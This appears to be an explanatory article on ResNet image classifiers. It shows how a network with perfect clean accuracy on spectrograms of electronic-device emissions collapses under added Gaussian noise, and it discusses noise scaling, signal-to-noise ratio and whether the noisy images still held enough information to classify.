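# Why residual networks with perfect test accuracy can fail under mild random noise

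## What is a residual network, and what does random noise do to its input?

A residual network, or ResNet, is a deep neural network in which each block adds a learned correction to its input instead of replacing it. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design for sorting photographs. Engineers now also use it on signals that they can draw as images, such as sounds, radio emissions and the output of gravitational-wave detectors. A residual network sometimes makes no mistakes on clean recordings but can fail when random noise is added. In *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) added noise to the inputs of a network with a perfect score on 18 electronic devices, and the score fell almost to zero.

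### Scores and labels

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network turns these into one number per class, called a logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest score.

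Softmax scores are always positive and sum to 1, so people can read them as probabilities, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains. This also means that an ordinary classifier always has a top-scoring class, even for a picture of pure static. The label doesn't show how close the top two scores were. If a disturbance in the input lowers the first logit from 2 to 1.4 and raises the second from 1 to 1.6, the label flips, although neither logit has changed much.

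Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each training example, it computes a loss, usually minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. A score of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.4, and a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Training then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The loss is computed only on the training examples, so inputs unlike them don't affect the weights.

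### The residual block

If x(i) is the list of numbers that enters block i, the block's output is

x(i+1) = x(i) + R(x(i)),

where R is the correction, which a few layers with learned weights compute from the same input. Take a block that works on two numbers. Suppose its correction leaves the first number alone and raises the second by half the amount by which the first exceeds it, or by nothing if the first is smaller. For the input (3, 1) the excess is 2, the correction is (0, 1) and the output is (3, 2). For the input (1, 3) the correction is (0, 0), and the block passes its input on unchanged.

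Residual networks were designed to make that second case easy. Before 2015, adding layers often made a network worse, even on its training data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, He and colleagues measured an error of 27.94% for a plain network of 18 layers and 28.54% for one of 34. The deeper network should have been able to do at least as well by copying the shallower one and passing the input unchanged through the extra layers, but training did not produce that solution. In a residual network, the input is added back to the correction, so layers can pass it through unchanged by shrinking the correction to zero. With this design, the error of the 34-layer network dropped to 25.03%.

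Real blocks differ from the formula in two small ways. The original design sets any negative values to zero after the addition, and where a block changes the size of its data, the direct path (the "shortcut") needs its own conversion step. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) analyses the case without either step. In that case, a signal can travel directly from any block to any later one, and the last output equals the first input plus the sum of all the corrections. The direct path also carries noise in the input, and the noise changes the corrections because each block computes its own from the noisy values.

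### The other operations

Convolutional layers do most of the computation in the correction. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each value under the grid by the matching weight and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same at every position, a grid responds to the same local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears.

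The rectifier, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so −1.5 becomes 0 and 2 stays 2. Pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small patch with a single number. For a patch holding 1, 4, 2 and 3, max pooling gives the largest value, 4, and average pooling gives the mean, 2.5.

Batch normalization keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. A batch normalization layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples. At test time, it uses averages stored during training, so the result for one example does not depend on the other examples in the batch.

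These stored values describe the training data, but the layer applies them to every input. Suppose the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 2. After normalization, the values from clean inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If noise changes the values reaching the layer to a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, the normalized values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the next layer receives values on a different scale from those it was trained on.

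ResNet-50, a common version, begins with one convolution and a pooling step. It then has sixteen blocks of three convolutions each, average pooling, and a final layer that produces the logits. It is named for its 50 layers with weights, which are the first convolution, the 48 convolutions in the blocks, and the final layer. The first pooling step and the convolutions shrink the image from 224 pixels on a side to 7.

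### Turning a signal into an image

A microphone or a voltage probe delivers one long row of numbers, and an image network needs a grid. The usual bridge is the spectrogram, a picture of a signal's strength by frequency and time. Its recipe, the short-time Fourier transform, is decades old, and McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, set it out step by step. The software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, for audible sound typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long. It multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that fades to nearly nothing at both ends, because abrupt edges would create false frequencies. Then it measures how strongly each frequency is present:

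X(k) = | Σ w(n) · x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N) |,

where x(n) are the N samples of the frame, w(n) is the window, the sum runs over all n, and k numbers the frequencies. Each frame yields one column of the picture, and the columns stand side by side in order of time. At 8,000 samples a second, a frame of 256 samples lasts 32 milliseconds, and neighbouring rows lie 8,000 / 256 = 31.25 hertz apart. A steady hum shows up as a horizontal line and a click as a vertical stripe.

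Spectrograms appeal to engineers largely because they work with existing, well-tested image networks almost unaltered. Grimes, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME*, wanted to recognise electronic devices from the stray signals they leak into the wiring. They turned each tenth of a second, or 200,000 voltage samples, into a 224 × 224 image and gave ResNet-18 three identical copies, since it expects red, green and blue channels. They reported that the network learned very quickly from these images, whereas a network given raw samples must first learn to extract the frequencies. *Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector* (2026) also uses spectrograms, with ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers sorting disturbances in a gravitational-wave detector into seven classes. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing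 Vision Models for Time Series Analysis*, argue that networks already trained on large numbers of photographs have a further advantage. Every row of an image is a sequence of continuous values, so such a network may have learned to recognise trends, periods and spikes before it is trained on any signals.

Still, position matters more in a spectrogram than in a photograph. A cat is the same cat in any corner of a photograph, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that a pattern moved far up a spectrogram's frequency axis can be a completely different sound. They also note that software often rescales the pixels to run from 0 to 1, and that the scaling has to match between training and use.

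### Gaussian noise and how to measure it

Gaussian noise adds a random value to each number in the input. These values are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero, so a pixel's noise can't be predicted from the noise in its neighbours. The chance of a value near v is proportional to e^(−v²/2σ²), where the standard deviation σ is the noise level and sets the width of the curve. About 68% of the values fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. With σ = 0.1, a pixel of 0.6 ends up between 0.5 and 0.7 about two times in three. Engineers favour this model partly because it is simple and partly because heat in any electrical circuit produces very similar noise.

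How strong the noise is at a given σ depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is half the full range, but if they run from 0 to 255, it is about 0.2% of the range and too small to see.

The effect also depends on where the noise enters. White noise in the original signal, which has equal power at all frequencies on average, spreads faintly across the whole spectrogram, but every pixel is still a magnitude of zero or more. Noise added directly to the finished image can make pixels negative. For example, adding −0.2 to a pixel of 0.05 gives −0.15, which no measurement of magnitude could produce.

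The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) sidesteps the question of units by comparing the noise with the signal itself. It is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, and engineers usually state it in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power).

Power is the average of the squared values, which for Gaussian noise is σ². If a signal has a power of 1, noise with σ = 0.5 has a power of 0.25, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 4, or about 6 decibels. With σ = 0.1, the SNR is 100, or 20 decibels. At 0 decibels, the signal and noise have equal power. Each doubling of σ lowers the SNR by about 6 decibels.

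### What a test score estimates

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore use one part of their data, the training set, to set the weights, and hold back another, the test set, to measure accuracy at the end. Many also keep a third part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the network. If they chose by test score, they could favour a version that happens to suit the test examples.

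Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test examples and gets every one right. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would do this only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower. This reasoning assumes that the examples are independent and that future inputs come from the same source. The thesis *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) likewise defines generalization as good performance on new inputs from the same underlying distribution. A test score is therefore an estimate of accuracy on more data drawn the same way.

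Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in the training and test data and the distribution of inputs a classifier receives later. Adding noise to every test example is a simple way to create this shift, since it changes the inputs but not their correct labels. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier labels correctly, and noise accuracy is the share it labels correctly after noise is added at a stated level. An adversarial example is also an altered input, but someone has chosen the direction of a slight change to make the classifier err.

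Accuracy can flatter a classifier when some classes are rare, so many studies report precision and recall for each class. Imagine a test set with 100 recordings of a router among those of other devices. The classifier answers "router" 80 times and is right 60 times. Its precision, the share of its "router" answers that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the router recordings that it finds, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

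F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a class cannot score well on precision or recall alone.

The macro F1-score is the unweighted average of the F1-scores of all classes, and it can fall well below accuracy. If a classifier gives every input the same label and there are ten classes of equal size, its accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing. The predicted class has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its F1-score is 0.18. The other nine classes have F1-scores of 0, which makes the macro F1-score about 0.02.

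## What happened when noise was added to a classifier with a perfect score?

Electronic devices give off faint electrical signals, called unintended radiated emissions (URE), because their filters are imperfect and their digital circuits switch at high speed. These signals differ enough between devices to identify which device produced them. Engineers can use them to work out which appliances are drawing power in a building, but eavesdroppers can also extract private information from them. Jha and colleagues trained a residual network to identify a device from a recording of its emissions, and then tested the network with noise.

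### The recordings

Their data came from *Flaming Moe* (2021), a public dataset of recordings from 18 small electronic devices, including a Linksys router, a Raspberry Pi, two Dell desktop computers, a fluorescent light and an Xbox One. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, made the recordings in 2016 in a room shielded against outside radio signals.

For each device, the engineers recorded four ten-minute segments, with the device running in every other one. They waited a minute before recording to let the device settle after starting. The equipment took 2 million samples a second, and a filter removed the 60-hertz mains hum. The equipment's clock was accurate to 2.5 parts per million, which means an error of at most 2.5 hertz at 1 megahertz, the highest frequency this sampling rate can capture.

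Sources differ on which sensor recorded the data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists the data as current clamp measurements, and *Preprocessing for Unintended Conducted Emissions Classification with ResNet* (Sheets, Bingham and colleagues, 2021) also describes a current transformer around each power cord. Jha and colleagues, like Grimes and colleagues before them, describe a voltage probe between the ground and neutral wires.

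With either sensor, very little varied in these recordings except the device. The room and equipment stayed the same, and every device had reached a steady state. Jha and colleagues call the dataset "idealized".

### The perfect score

Each device had two 600-second recordings at 2 million samples a second, or 2.4 billion samples in total. Jha and colleagues cut these into half-second stretches of 1 million samples and turned each stretch into a spectrogram, which produced 2,400 images per device and 43,200 in all. They trained a ResNet-50 on 70% of the images and kept the other 12,960 for testing. If the split was even across devices, each device had 720 test images.

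They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and normalized the pixel values to a standard scale. Training consisted of ten passes through the 30,240 training images in batches of 32, which came to 945 steps per pass and 9,450 in total. They adjusted the weights with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

The loss fell from 2.7 to 0.05. Equal scores for all 18 classes would give a loss of ln 18, or 2.89, so the network started out barely better than guessing. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a score of about 0.95 for the correct class.

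On the test images, precision, recall and F1-score were 1.00 for all 18 classes. Because these figures are rounded to two decimals, the classifier could have missed up to three of the 720 images in each class. Grimes and colleagues had already come close to 100% on the same data with the smaller ResNet-18.

A much simpler method also does well on signals of this kind. Vann, Karnowski and colleagues (2018), in *A Dimensionally Aligned Signal Projection for Classification of Unintended Radiated Emissions*, recorded 14 household devices at the same sampling rate. They computed features that describe how the frequencies in a signal line up, for example as multiples of one another. A linear classifier, which only weighs and adds its inputs, reached 99.1% accuracy, and 98.9% with just three features. Clean recordings of a few steady devices are evidently easy to tell apart, so a perfect score on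 them is weak evidence of how well a network copes with harder conditions.

Jha and colleagues had a related worry that people would conclude from the perfect score that there was nothing more to learn from the dataset.

### Three levels of noise

The test added Gaussian noise to the network's inputs at three levels and left its weights unchanged. The table gives the averages over the 18 classes.

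| Noise level (σ) | Mean precision | Mean recall | Mean F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Mean recall equals accuracy when all classes are the same size, so accuracy under noise was about 95% at σ = 0.1, 47% at σ = 0.25 and 4% at σ = 0.5.

The results table identifies the classes only by number, from 0 to 17. Even at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.1, some classes did worse than the average suggests. Seven still had an F1-score of 1.00, but class 13 had dropped to 0.74, with the network recognising only 58% of that device's images.

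At σ = 0.25, the average F1-score was 0.41, but scores for individual device classes ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Seven classes scored 0.00, which means that the network recognised at most about three of the 720 images in each. Three classes still scored highly: 0.95 for class 6, 0.96 for class 17 and 0.97 for class 2. The remaining eight scored between 0.04 and 0.81.

The F1-scores at σ = 0.1 partly predicted which classes would fail under stronger noise. Of the seven classes with the lowest scores at that level, six had fallen to zero by σ = 0.25, while class 1 still scored 0.69. Class 12 also scored zero at σ = 0.25, despite a perfect score at σ = 0.1.

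### One label for almost everything

At σ = 0.5, 16 of the 18 classes had a precision and recall of 0.00. Class 3 had a recall of 0.04. Class 17 had a recall of 0.73 but a precision of 0.04, so about 96% of the inputs classified as class 17 belonged to other classes.

Those two numbers imply that the network gave the label 17 to between about 90% and 98% of the 12,960 test images. A recall of 0.73 means that about 526 of the 720 images of class 17 received the correct label. If these made up exactly 4% of all the images with that label, there would be about 13,100 such images, more than the whole test set, so the true precision must be a little above 0.04. The lower limit, about 11,600 images, combines the most that rounding allows for the precision, 0.045, with the lowest recall that rounds to 0.73. The upper limit comes from the figures for class 3, which imply that at least 250 images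 received the label 3.

Jha and colleagues did not publish a confusion matrix, a table of how many images from each class received each label. The counts here are calculated from their rounded figures, assuming 720 test images per class.

A network that gave all 12,960 images the label 17 would have an accuracy of 1 in 18, or 5.6%, the same as random guessing. Its macro F1-score would be 0.006, close to the 0.008 that Jha and colleagues report in their abstract. The real network was slightly less accurate. Its mean recall was 0.04, or about 555 correct images, compared with 720 for the constant label.

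The classifier's accuracy fell below chance because it gave the label 17 to at least 90% of the images from the other 17 devices, but to only 73% of the images from class 17. The label therefore still depended on the device to some extent, even at this noise level.

The same arithmetic shows that errors had begun to concentrate on a single label at much lower noise levels, and that this label changed as the noise increased. At σ = 0.1, class 7 had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.62, so about 440 images from other devices received its label, roughly two thirds of all errors at that level. At σ = 0.25, class 7's scores had dropped to zero and the most common label was 5, assigned to about 5,000 images but correct for only about 700. At σ = 0.5, class 5's scores were also zero, and the most common label was 17.

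At each noise level, most of the errors, from many different devices, went to a single label. If the noise had only made similar devices harder to tell apart, each device would probably have been confused with the few that resemble it. The noise seems instead to have moved nearly all the images in a common direction inside the network, into a region that belonged to one class at σ = 0.25 and to another at σ = 0.5. Confirming this would take measurements inside the network, not just F1-scores.

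### What the attribution maps showed

Jha and colleagues also looked at which parts of a spectrogram the network relied on. They used integrated gradients, a method that gives every pixel a positive or negative number for its contribution to the score of a class. The method starts from a baseline image, which contains no signal of interest, and changes it gradually into the real one. Along the way, it measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel. The contribution of pixel j is

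A(j) = (x(j) − b(j)) × average of ∂F/∂x(j) along the path,

where x is the real image, b is the baseline and F is the score. The contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images. If the real image scores 0.9 for "router" and the baseline scores 0.1, they sum to 0.8.

A steady device produces horizontal lines in its spectrogram, so Jha and colleagues expected the contributions to form horizontal bands. For the ResNet-50, they found pixels with positive and negative contributions mixed in both directions, without clear bands. The bands did appear in the maps for a second network in the paper, a stochastic residual network, which adds random noise between its blocks.

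The maps suggest that the classifier failed because it relied on the exact values of scattered pixels, so noise in those pixels could change its answer directly. A network that combines evidence along a whole row can average out much of the noise, because the noise in each pixel is independent.

This explanation is uncertain because the maps cover one correctly classified image per class, and a map of a single image can be speckled even if the network uses the right frequencies overall. Grimes and colleagues made maps with a different method, LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the score changes. Jha and colleagues criticise those maps for lacking bands as well, but horizontal bands appeared when Grimes and colleagues added up their maps over 400 spectrograms.

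Jha and colleagues smoothed their maps with a "noise tunnel", which adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the results. They don't report how strong the noise was. If it was strong enough to make the ResNet-50 mislabel the copies, the mixed-up maps may partly result from the fragility they are supposed to explain.

### What the experiment leaves open

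The team presented a shorter version at MILCOM 2023, a military communications conference, under the title *Neural SDEs for Robust and Explainable Analysis of Electromagnetic Unintended Radiated Emissions*. It reports the same averages but gives individual results only for classes 1, 2 and 3. Because it omits the row for class 17, readers can't tell that the classifier gave almost every image the same label. It also leaves the same questions about the method unanswered.

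The most important of these is the scale of σ. Jha and colleagues write that they normalized the images and added noise to "the input data", but they don't give the range of the pixel values or say which step came first. Without the range, a reader can't tell how heavy the noise was at σ = 0.5. It also matters whether the noise was added before or after resizing, because shrinking an image usually averages neighbouring pixels, which would weaken any noise already added.

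The paper also doesn't explain how the 30% of images used for testing were chosen. Each device has only two recordings, each cut into 1,200 half-second pieces. If the choice was random, nearly every test image had close neighbours from the same recording in the training set, which makes the perfect clean score weaker evidence that the classifier works on new recordings.

All the results appear to come from one trained ResNet-50, since the team reports no repeated runs. Training involves chance, for example in batch order, so two networks with the same clean score could respond differently to noise. The collapse at σ = 0.5 is so large that a repeat would probably show it again, at least with the same data and settings. It is much less certain that the same seven classes would fail at σ = 0.25, or that class 17 would again be the label given to nearly every image.

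The experiment also didn't include an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on noisy spectrograms. It compared the ordinary network only with the stochastic one, which kept an F1-score of 0.93 at all three noise levels, so the noise probably hadn't destroyed the information in the images. But the stochastic network has noise built into its layers, while the ordinary one was trained only on clean images. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ordinary network failed because of its architecture or because its training data contained no noise.

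## How small was the noise, and did it leave enough signal to classify?

Jha and colleagues call the noise in their test "modest", but they don't give the scale of the pixel values they added it to. Whether the strongest level, σ = 0.5, was modest depends on that scale.

### Two readings of σ = 0.5

If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 was half the full range, which is heavy noise. It would push a mid-grey pixel (0.5) below black or above white about one time in three.

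The noise may instead have come after normalization, in which software subtracts a mean from every pixel and divides the result by a standard deviation. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, divide by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, the usual values for networks trained on photographs. Dividing by 0.225 stretches the scale about 4.4 times, so noise with σ = 0.5 after normalization equals noise with σ = 0.5 × 0.225 ≈ 0.11 on pixels from 0 to 1.

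Jha and colleagues could also have normalized the pixels with the mean and standard deviation of their own spectrograms. The normalized pixels would then have a power of 1, and noise with σ = 0.5 would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels.

The public benchmark ImageNet-C helps to judge these numbers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it as a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. For Gaussian noise, this code scales the pixels to run from 0 to 1, adds noise with σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, and clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

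| Stated σ | If the pixels ran from 0 to 1 | If the noise came after division by 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, between levels 1 and 2 | 0.02, well below level 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, just below level 4 | 0.06, below level 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, above level 5 | 0.11, just below level 2 |

If the noise was added to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest noise exceeded the benchmark's range. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) added four levels to the benchmark's five to cover the whole range from clean images to pure noise. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of images, leaves out even level 5 because damage that strong often hides the object and makes classification "impractical". If the noise was added after normalization, it never exceeded level 2, and "modest" is a fair description.

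It seems somewhat more likely that the noise was added after normalization. Many programs normalize each image while loading it, so adding noise afterwards is simplest. But this is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe the code.

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, a 2022 paper that used the ImageNet-C code, gives the noise a variance of 0.26, but in the code 0.26 is the standard deviation. A variance of 0.26 would mean σ = 0.51 and almost four times as much noise power as the code adds.

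The same σ can also be mild for a large image and severe for a small one. For 32×32-pixel images, the code in YAMLE lowers the five levels to between 0.04 and 0.10, so the strongest noise for a small image is close to the weakest for a large one. This is probably because a large image shows the same object with many more pixels, which gives a classifier more noisy values to average.

### The noise in the whole image

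The noise level σ describes the noise in a single pixel value. The size of the whole disturbance is its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared noise values. Each squared value averages σ², so n of them add up to about nσ², and the length is about σ√n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Noise with σ = 0.5 therefore has a length of about 194, the same as a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5.

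This length hardly varies from one draw of noise to the next, because large values in some pixels balance small ones in others. With σ = 0.5, it nearly always falls between 193 and 195. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the noisy copies of an image as points close to the surface of a sphere around it. For colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and σ = 0.1, the sphere's radius is 5.54.

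Clipping shortens the noise. On a black pixel, it removes every negative value and therefore half of the noise's power. Rusak and colleagues give an average length of 135 for σ = 0.5 on photographs. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports an average of 99.3 for level 5 of ImageNet-C. Without clipping, that length would be about σ√n, which is 147 for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

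Clipping also brightens dark areas, since only the positive noise remains there. With σ = 0.5, a black background would rise to an average of about 0.2. If the device spectrograms had dark backgrounds, clipping would have shifted them all in the same direction, which might help explain why the network gave nearly all of them the same label. Jha and colleagues don't say whether they clipped the noisy images.

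Rusak and colleagues also measured how much noise an ordinary ResNet-50 can withstand on photographs. They added random noise to each photograph and strengthened it until the network's label became wrong. The median L2 norm of the noise at that point was 39.0, or σ of roughly 0.1 on pixels from 0 to 1. If Jha and colleagues added their noise after normalization, their strongest level was about the same. At that level, an ordinary ResNet-50 still labels nearly half of all photographs correctly among 1,000 classes, whereas the device classifier got 96% of its images wrong with only 18 classes.

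Noise can have a large norm and still leave an image readable, because almost all of it is unrelated to the differences between classes. Suppose that two devices differ only in one horizontal line of the spectrogram, which crosses all 224 columns and is brighter by 0.3 for the first device. With σ = 0.5, a classifier that uses only one pixel of the line and puts its threshold halfway between the two brightness values, 0.15 from each, will be wrong 38% of the time.

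The average of all 224 pixels is far more reliable. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√224 = 0.033. The noise causes a mistake only if it moves the average by at least 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about four times in a million.

If the line is brighter by only 0.03, the threshold is less than half a standard deviation away, and the classifier is wrong 33% of the time. No other classifier could do better from that line alone. Heavy noise on a spectrogram can therefore hide faint lines, but a network that averages along strong lines can still detect them easily.

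If the three colour channels hold copies of one spectrogram, each with independent noise, the network can average them to reduce σ from 0.5 to 0.29 without using neighbouring pixels. If the software adds the noise before copying the spectrogram, all three channels contain the same noise and averaging them doesn't reduce it.

### Noise at the sensor

In a real building, most noise would enter at the sensor, before the software computes a spectrogram. The Fourier transform then largely separates signal from noise, because white noise spreads over all frequencies while a steady tone stays in one frequency bin (one row of the spectrogram).

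The size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. Take a tone of amplitude A that completes a whole number of cycles in a frame of N samples, with no fading at the ends of the frame. The transform multiplies the samples by a wave of the same frequency and adds up the products. These average A/2, so the sum is AN/2 and its power is A²N²/4. The noise values have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an average power of Nσ² in each bin. The ratio of the two is

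(A²N²/4) / (Nσ²) = (A²/2σ²) × (N/2).

Since the power of the tone is A²/2, the factor A²/2σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio before the transform. The transform multiplies it by N/2.

Sheets and colleagues used frames of 131,072 samples for the Oak Ridge recordings, which gives a gain of 65,536, or 48 decibels. They added white noise to the sensor samples with a standard deviation 10 or 15 times that of the recordings. At 10 times, the noise had 100 times the power of the recordings, so the signal-to-noise ratio was −20 decibels. A single-tone signal would still have about 650 times the noise's power in its own frequency bin, a ratio of 28 decibels.

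Real devices divide their power among many frequencies. A tone with 1% of the power would be 8 decibels above the noise, and one with 0.1% would be 2 decibels below it. Sheets and colleagues set the noise using the standard deviation over all devices, so the noise was larger relative to the signal for devices with weak emissions. A window that tapers at both ends lowers the tones by a few more decibels relative to the noise.

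Each doubling of N adds 3 decibels to the gain if the tone stays steady for the whole frame. Sheets and colleagues trained and tested a residual network in noise 15 times as strong as the signal. Its accuracy was 61.5% with frames of about 32,000 samples, 68.9% with frames twice as long, and 73.2% with frames of 131,072. Longer frames also separate neighbouring frequencies better, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each effect.

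The transform does not reduce noise added to the finished spectrogram. That noise is as strong on a bright line as in the gaps between lines, and a network can reduce it only by averaging over pixels. It is therefore a poor model of noise in the wiring, although Jha and colleagues wrote that their noise mimicked possible real-world conditions. Converting one kind of noise into the other would require the frame length and the scaling of the spectrograms, which they do not give.

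The difference is especially large for logarithmic spectrograms, which engineers use because the power of strong and weak lines can differ a millionfold. Suppose a line has a power of 1,000,000 (60 decibels) and a gap has a power of 1 (0 decibels). Noise at the sensor adds an average power of 1,000 to both. The line rises by only 0.004 decibels, but the gap rises to 30 decibels, hiding any signal weaker than the noise.

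*PERSA+* (2021), a method for preparing sounds for a classifier, produces such a floor on purpose. It adds the power of randomly generated noise to the power in each pixel, takes the logarithm and subtracts the picture's mean. Subtracting the mean removes a uniform rise but can't restore lines below the floor.

Gaussian noise added to a logarithmic spectrogram disturbs strong lines as much as weak ones. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers 80 decibels, σ = 0.5 is 40 decibels, so the apparent power of a pixel is often 10,000 times too high or too low. Even σ = 0.11 is about 9 decibels, a factor of 8. White noise at the sensor causes random variations of about 5.6 decibels in bins that contain only noise, and much smaller variations on strong lines. If Jha and colleagues used logarithmic spectrograms, which they don't specify, their test damaged the strong lines, the clearest evidence for classification,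 in a way that sensor noise would not.

### Lost information or a failing model

Studies of noise, including Ford and colleagues', usually assume that noise doesn't change the correct label. A noisy recording of a router is still a recording of a router. But a label can be correct even when nobody could work it out from the noisy input.

Noise can make a classifier's accuracy collapse in two ways. It may make the classes indistinguishable, in which case no classifier could succeed. Or it may leave them distinguishable but spoil the details that the classifier relies on. Better training or a better design can help only in the second case.

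The noisy images still contained enough information to classify most of them, since the stochastic residual network in the device experiment had a mean recall of 0.93 at σ = 0.5. The best possible accuracy on those images must therefore be at least 93%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%, and lost information can account for at most 7 of those 96 percentage points. This assumes that both networks received noise on the same scale, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

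Photographs also remain recognisable in heavy noise. Across the five Gaussian noise levels of ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 29% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 67% for one they had trained with noise. They trained another ResNet-50 on noise from a second network, which was trained to produce the most harmful noise it could. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to make this ResNet-50 err was 136.7, slightly above the average length for σ = 0.5, so it could still label about half of the photographs correctly at a noise level above the one that *SwordBench* rejected as impractical.

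A classifier's failure proves much less, because a different classifier might have succeeded. Showing that the information is gone requires a calculation that covers every possible classifier, as the calculation for the faint line does.

Tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, show that failure under noise can be misleading. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) reports about 18% accuracy on MNIST under noise with a variance of 0.05 (σ = 0.22), compared with 63% on small colour photographs. It attributes the difference to the digits' uniform backgrounds, which even slight noise disrupts.

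The noise probably did not hide the digits, though. Cohen and Gilmore tested networks on MNIST with Gaussian and two other kinds of noise, at the five ImageNet-C severity levels. An ordinary convolutional network averaged 76.4% accuracy. The same network reached 91.7% with an added rule that adjusts its values according to their neighbours, and a plain network without convolutions reached 97.1%.

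The Oak Ridge recordings provide an even clearer case. With noise 15 times as strong as the signal, Sheets and colleagues' residual network reached 73.2% accuracy on spectra but only 11.1% when they trained and tested it on the raw samples. The Fourier transform computes the spectra from those samples alone, so the samples contained at least as much information about the devices, but the network failed to extract it.

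## Does the same collapse occur with other kinds of signal?

Identifying a radio transmitter closely resembles the 18-device task. Transmitters of the same model differ slightly in their filters, amplifiers and oscillators, which leaves a faint fingerprint in every pulse. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 transmitters from a single batch in an echo-free chamber and trained a residual network to tell them apart.

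Unlike the device classifier, this network was trained on noisy signals. White and colleagues made seven copies of each training pulse and added Gaussian noise to give them signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) of 0 to 30 decibels, in steps of 5. They used a plain pulse of 10 microseconds and a chirp of 50 microseconds, whose frequency sweeps across 40 megahertz. At an SNR of 25 decibels, the macro F1-score was above 0.98 for both waveforms. At 10 decibels, it was 0.71 for the plain pulse and 0.57 for the chirp. At 0 decibels, it was close to 1/12, the level of random guessing.

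Noise training didn't prevent this collapse, probably because the fingerprint is much weaker than the pulse that carries it. Suppose the differences between two transmitters make up 1% of the signal's power. At an SNR of 25 decibels, these differences have about three times as much power as the noise. At 10 decibels, the noise has ten times as much power as the differences, and at 0 decibels it has a hundred times as much.

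The network's design also mattered. On the plain pulse at 10 decibels, an Inception-type convolutional network scored 0.31, compared with the residual network's 0.71, so much of the Inception network's failure was avoidable. At 0 decibels, all the classifiers compared were near chance. That makes it more plausible that the noise had hidden the fingerprints, but doesn't prove it.

All these results come from one recording session. The dataset has two more, one from the following day and one with transmitters heated on a hot plate, but White and colleagues left tests across sessions to future work. So even the score at 25 decibels doesn't show whether the network would recognise the same transmitters a day later.

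### Types of radio modulation

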